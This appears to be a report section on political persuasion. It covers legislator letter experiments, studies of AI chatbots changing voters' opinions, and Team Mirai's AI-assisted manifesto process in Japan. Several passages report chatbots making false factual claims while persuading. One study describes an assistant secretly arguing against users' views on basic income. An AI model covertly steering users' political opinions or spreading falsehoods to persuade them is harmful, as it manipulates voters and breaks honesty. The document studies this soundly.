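Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated these explanations with the help of eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state:

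1. The researchers identified four positions for each legislator that were likely to have little support in the district.
2. They surveyed voters and excluded the few who already agreed with their legislator on all four.
3. Each legislator sent randomly chosen voters a letter stating a position they had not shared. Depending on the experiment, other voters got no letter or one that mentioned no position.
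4. About a week later, an apparently unrelated survey asked voters about the issues and the legislator.

In the first experiment, a letter from one legislator made voters 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him. The other seven legislators sent either a short letter with almost no argument or a longer one with detailed reasons. On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), the short letter moved opinion by 0.039 and the long one by 0.022. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the arguments helped.

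The letters did not make voters who had disagreed with a legislator's position think less of the legislator. Broockman and Butler could rule out a drop in approval of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A candidate who expects this reaction has much less reason to follow a forecast of what voters want.

The effects were small, though, so most people who disagreed with a legislator still disagreed afterward. Only 33 percent of voters in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second answered the follow-up survey, and no opponent attacked the legislators' positions in the meantime. A candidate in a close race would face more resistance.

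### How far AI conversations move people

An AI system doesn't have a legislator's authority, but it can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* measured how much talking with an AI changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults. Each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group.

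Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

About 30 percent of that combination's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims of any kind, but the falsehoods may not have added to the effect. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A campaign might therefore be able to correct its bot's errors without making it much less persuasive.

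In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, reports samples of more than 5,800 people for the candidates and 500 for a local ballot measure in the United States.

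Conversations with the chatbots changed candidate preferences by more than video ads usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the bots seemed most effective with people who had opposed the candidate the bot supported, and facts worked better than talk about personality. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, but the models still made some false claims, especially when arguing for right-wing positions (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

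By 2026, AI was also beating skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to research issues they had chosen and then argue with members of the public by text. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to various groups of humans.

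AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. A campaign that replaces volunteers with AI in text conversations could gain from this if voters read the longer replies outside a paid study.

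### When few people choose to talk

Researchers usually pay the participants in these experiments to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 people in three US states to use it at least ten times a week. For some of them, the assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

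After five weeks, only a third of this group had seen a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, but 40 percent had still seen no mention by the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the group's opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much.

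The open conversation changed support for one proposal, paying everyone $1,500 a month, by 21 percentage points when the question was yes-or-no. The hidden campaign changed it by about one point, which could be chance. AI can therefore be very persuasive in an experiment and still have little influence on an electorate.

Campaign bots start conversations themselves, but they also have trouble getting voters to take part. In the Wisconsin campaign that texted 1.1 million voters, about 1 percent replied. If every reply had led to a conversation that moved the voter by 10 points, average opinion among everyone texted would have moved by 0.1 points. If the effect had faded as it did in the British study, about 0.04 points would have remained a month later. A politician's public statements reach far more people, so they may change more opinions in total even if each person moves less.

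### When both campaigns persuade

Rival campaigns can use the same tools, which is another reason to expect little effect. A small open model that the British researchers trained for persuasion was at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a campaign doesn't need much money to catch up. If both campaigns reach the same undecided voters with equally good arguments, the effects on the vote should roughly cancel. The experiments didn't test this, because each participant heard from only one side.

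Persuasion can change voters and platforms even if neither campaign gains votes. If each campaign mostly reaches its own supporters and makes their views more extreme, the median voter stays in place but voters become more polarized. In Bonomi's model, both platforms then move away from the center. In the model by Balart and colleagues, platforms move apart even though the campaigns' ads offset each other. Persuasion also has a net effect when both parties argue for the same policy, or when a candidate promotes a policy that her rival ignores.

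### Telling following from leading

Researchers often compare platforms with public opinion to judge whether politicians respond to voters. In the example that opened this section, all three platforms would pass a test based on voters' current preferences, because each matched the median voter's view exactly. But when persuasion was cheap, the campaign had produced most of that agreement by changing voters' opinions rather than the platform.

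The order in which a platform and public opinion change is limited evidence of whether a candidate led voters or followed them. A candidate who changes her platform first may have led voters, or she may have had a good forecast of where opinion was going. If opinion changes first, she may have followed it, or her campaign may have spent a year preparing voters for a policy it had already chosen. Predictive AI makes such forecasting and preparation more likely, because a campaign can forecast how opinion will change by itself and how it would change after a round of ads.

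A campaign's internal records, such as dated drafts of the platform, the forecasts staff saw and the messages they sent, could show whether the campaign chose a policy because it was popular or made it popular after choosing it. Interviews with the same voters before and after the campaign announced the policy could show whether they changed their minds about the policy or about the candidate.

Experiments could measure how much a campaign changed voters' opinions. Suppose support for a policy rises from 45 to 55 percent in towns where the campaign sends messages, and from 45 to 53 percent in randomly chosen towns where it sends none. The messages account for about two of the ten points. The other eight could include the candidate's influence, because voters everywhere may have heard her on the news. To measure that influence, researchers would have to vary who learns her position, as Broockman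 and Butler did with letters.

Researchers could find out whether platforms follow opinion by giving accurate opinion forecasts to randomly chosen campaigns, but nobody has yet run this experiment. They would have to forecast what voters would think without the campaign's own ads. Otherwise, a candidate could appear to follow voters' opinions when her ads were about to change those opinions to match her platform.

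## Team Mirai, a Japanese party that builds its manifesto with AI

Team Mirai ("Team Future"), a small Japanese party, publishes its manifesto along with the changes that people suggest. Campaigns usually keep their forecasts and drafts private, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a platform followed public opinion. Team Mirai uses AI to collect and sort what people tell it, whereas most of the tools covered so far predict what people will think or try to persuade them.

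### From fifth place in Tokyo to 11 seats

Takahiro Anno, the party's founder and leader, is an AI engineer and science fiction writer. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as an independent. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) reports that his AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters and that he came fifth of 56 candidates. According to *Community by Design* (2025), his platform had the highest approval of any in that election. He still won only about 2 percent of the vote, so high approval of a platform does not always bring votes.

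Anno founded Team Mirai in May 2025. He told The Japan Times (2025) that he had no organised bloc of voters and called the campaign "baseless, fameless and fundless".

| Election | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Tokyo, July 2024 | 154,638 | About 2% | Fifth place |
| Upper house, party lists, July 2025 | 1,517,890 | 2.56% | 1 seat |
| Lower house, party lists, February 2026 | 3,813,749 | 6.66% | 11 seats |

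The party had aimed for five seats in 2026. In one region, it won enough votes for two more seats than it received, but it had no eligible candidates left on its list there.

### How a suggestion reaches the manifesto

A report from Hamada City (2024) describes how Anno's 2024 campaign worked in three stages: listening to voters, refining the manifesto and explaining it. The party has since added new tools, and the process now runs roughly as follows:

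1. The party gathers opinions. In 2024 Anno's team analysed social media posts to map voters' concerns. The party now also runs AI interviews, in which software asks people for their views.
2. Anyone can propose a change to the manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers edit code together. People who don't want to use GitHub directly can talk to a chatbot that passes on their suggestion.
3. The party's policy team accepts the proposal, draws on it for a broader edit or turns it down.
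4. GitHub displays the new text and keeps a record of the proposals and edits.
5. An AI version of Anno answers questions about the manifesto. During the 2025 campaign it gave more than 24,000 answers.

Anno told HuffPost Korea that the party had changed its manifesto during an election because of citizens' proposals, but he didn't give an example (조, 2026, *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*).

Team Mirai's 2026 manifesto promised parents of two children a 10 percent cut in income tax. Suppose a mother of two who pays 40,000 yen a year in income tax tells the party's chatbot that she would save only 4,000 yen, and the chatbot drafts a sentence that promises low earners a cash payment. GitHub shows the draft beside the current wording. If the policy team accepts it, anyone can compare the old text with the new and see which proposal led to the change. If several people have made the same point, the team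 may write its own version and thank them all.

### What happened to 8,559 proposals

The number of proposals grew enormously between Anno's first two campaigns, according to figures in *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 104 | 8,559 |
| Proposals accepted directly | 85 | 192 |
| Share accepted directly | 82% | 2.2% |

The party accepted 192 proposals in 2025, of which 159 were about policy and 33 were about the system itself. The policy team also drew on 95 others when it combined related suggestions. In total it used 254 policy proposals, about three times as many as in 2024 but only 3 percent of those it received.

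Many of the proposals may have repeated each other or been impractical, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the party ignored people. But the team had little time for each one. The party had received more than 1,700 proposals by the end of May, so the rest must have arrived at roughly 130 a day until the election in July.

Other citizens did little of the work of sorting through the proposals. Only one proposal, for a new section on human rights, drew more than 100 comments, and the rest drew about ten at most, according to *What happened with the "new section on Advancing the Human Rights Situation?"* (2025).

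AI can group proposals that express the same concern in different words. After the election, the developer nishio (2025, *Policy Pullic Utilization Project*) had a language model read the full text and edits of each proposal and list the concerns behind it. The next step was to convert each concern into a list of numbers so that software could group similar ones. The experiment cost only $30, but it came too late to affect the 2025 manifesto.

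The model also had to infer people's concerns from the changes they proposed. In nishio's view, the AI should have asked people about their concerns during the original conversations. The chat logs might have contained better evidence, but users hadn't agreed to have them used this way. Having an AI interview people directly about their concerns could avoid the problem.

### Open proposals and private forecasts

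A campaign can use synthetic voters to compare policies it has already thought of. With an open call for proposals, real people can also point out problems that nobody on the campaign knew about, as the mother in the example did. But a party can't learn from 8,559 proposals how many votes any of them would win, so it still needs a poll to find that out.

The public record lets journalists and voters check whether the party quietly dropped a promise or adopted a suggestion from a particular group, but rivals can read it too. In the private polling model, candidates who share a forecast move closer together, and public proposals could also bring parties closer together if several parties used them. That would give Team Mirai no advantage over its rivals, but Anno told 조 that the party's greatest success would be to improve decision-making throughout Japanese politics.

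Anno also describes seats as a means, not a goal. In the summary of its 2025 manifesto, チームみらい's *政策マニフェスト 要約版*, the party promises to listen to diverse voices and to change its policies when it finds a better answer. A party that cared only about votes could make the same promise. How Team Mirai acts when a good policy is unpopular would be better evidence of its motives.

### Who takes part and who decides

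Even if every proposal in 2025 had come from a different Team Mirai voter, fewer than 0.6 percent of the party's voters would have made one. People who enjoy discussing policy with a chatbot probably differ from other voters. That difference matters less for finding ideas than for measuring opinion, since a good correction to a tax policy is useful whoever suggests it, but it still affects which problems the party hears about.

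Mirai Gikai, the party's website for opinions on bills before parliament, also lets one person submit many opinions. If 500 people submitted one opinion each and 50 people submitted ten each, those 50 would supply half of the opinions but make up only 9 percent of the participants. Anno plans to link the site to Japan's national ID system to deal with mass submissions, but an ID check wouldn't bring in the people who never take part.

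Summaries can lose unusual views. nishio tried to load about 20,000 items into Polis, a tool that groups people by how they vote on statements, but the dataset was too large, so nishio used a tenth of the items. If only five of the 20,000 items had raised a particular concern, the sample had a 59 percent chance of missing all five.

Polis partly keeps large groups from outvoting small ones. *Community by Design* explains that Polis ranks statements by multiplying together their support in each group. If one group has 80 percent of the participants and another has 20 percent, a statement needs support from both to rank high.

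| Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 90% | 26% | 0.09 |

The statement with moderate support in both groups ranks first, although the larger group's favourite has more support overall. The smaller group's priority comes last in both the ranking and overall support. A party that wanted to protect minorities would have to look for their priorities separately.

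The party's leaders make the final decisions, and until recently they made them out of public view. In October 2026 Anno wrote that the party had let people give their opinions and had announced its decisions, but that everything in between had remained a "black box". *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes his plan to publish the party's internal targets, some of its spending, and videos of the meetings where it decides how to vote on bills.

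Anno acknowledges that this kind of openness is hard to keep up. The Czech Pirate Party used to hold its internal debates on a public forum, but in 2024 its members voted to let only members and registered supporters read them. Team Mirai will also withhold personal information and anything that experts, affected people or other parties tell it off the record.

The party was far behind its targets. By 30 October it had collected 2,741 of the 10,000 opinions it wanted by the end of the year. It had planned to put every top-priority bill in the autumn session of parliament through its full process of listening to the public and refining policy, but 日本時事新聞 reports 0 percent progress. It had also held none of its 20 planned public discussions. It had done better on two subjects it chose itself, unemployment caused by AI and defence against AI cyberattacks. On both, it had listened to the public,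 drafted recommendations and submitted them to the government.

The party has set itself a strict test for claiming that public opinion influenced the government. The government must promise something specific that it had not already announced, and the party must record which AI interviews led to which questions in parliament. A similar record for the manifesto would show much more clearly why the policy team accepted one proposal and rejected another.

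Consultation also doesn't prevent leaders from misjudging an issue. In June 2025 Anno asked in an online post whether health insurance should cover drugs for asthma attacks when patients had skipped preventive treatment. Critics questioned the party's medical expertise. Eight days later he apologised and said he had never meant to make patients uneasy, but maintained that an ageing country faced hard choices about health spending.

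### Standing apart on the consumption tax

Team Mirai opposes cutting Japan's consumption tax, which several of its rivals want to reduce. In October 2026 the lower house began debating a bill to cut the tax on food, and the Democratic Party for the People submitted an alternative the same day. Another opposition party, Sanseito, proposed a single rate of 5 percent for all goods.

In the interview with 조, Anno argued that the tax pays for social security, so cutting it would pass the cost to future generations. He added that people with high incomes would save the most because they spend the most, and that raising the tax again later would be politically difficult. He would rather lower social insurance premiums and send automatic payments to people who need them. One reply is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, so a cut in the food tax could still help them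 more relative to what they earn.

In July Anno urged Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to change course on a tax cut despite her election pledge, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*. If he is right about the effects of a cut, he is refusing to pander. But the position could also win votes from people who oppose a cut, since the simulations with several parties show that a small party can do well by taking positions far from its rivals'. Anno defended the policy with economic arguments rather than suggestions from the public, so it is also weak evidence that open proposals make parties differ.

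On other matters, Team Mirai has worked closely with its rivals. In December 2025 it reached an agreement on digital policy with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, then voted for the government's supplementary budget. It has also set a target of never boycotting parliamentary debates.

### Imitators and the limits of one case

Other parties have shown interest in Anno's tools. *Community by Design* reports that similar systems for collecting opinion spread during Japan's general election in October 2024. In the clearest case of a rival party adopting Team Mirai's software, Komeito began using a different tool, an AI fact-checker, in 2025. That is a much smaller step than letting the public propose changes to a manifesto. Fact-checking experts objected that a political party shouldn't run an AI fact-checker, because it could end up suppressing speech. Anno replied that he didn't think it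 would lead directly to that.

The party's rapid growth doesn't show that its method wins votes. Voters may have liked its policies, its leader or its promise not to attack opponents. It also campaigned conventionally, spending about 41 million yen on online advertising in 2025, more than a fifth of its total spending, according to 日本時事新聞's *チームみらい本部、初の収支報告で支出1億8619万円* (2026). The figures on proposals come from 2024 and 2025, before the party's biggest success.

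Japan's electoral system also helped. Team Mirai won all 11 of its lower house seats from party lists, which give seats even to parties with a small share of the vote. It won none of the 289 seats that go to the candidate with the most votes. A US House candidate with Team Mirai's 6.66 percent of the vote would lose badly, so the Japanese result is weak evidence about whether an American campaign could win with a platform chosen this way.
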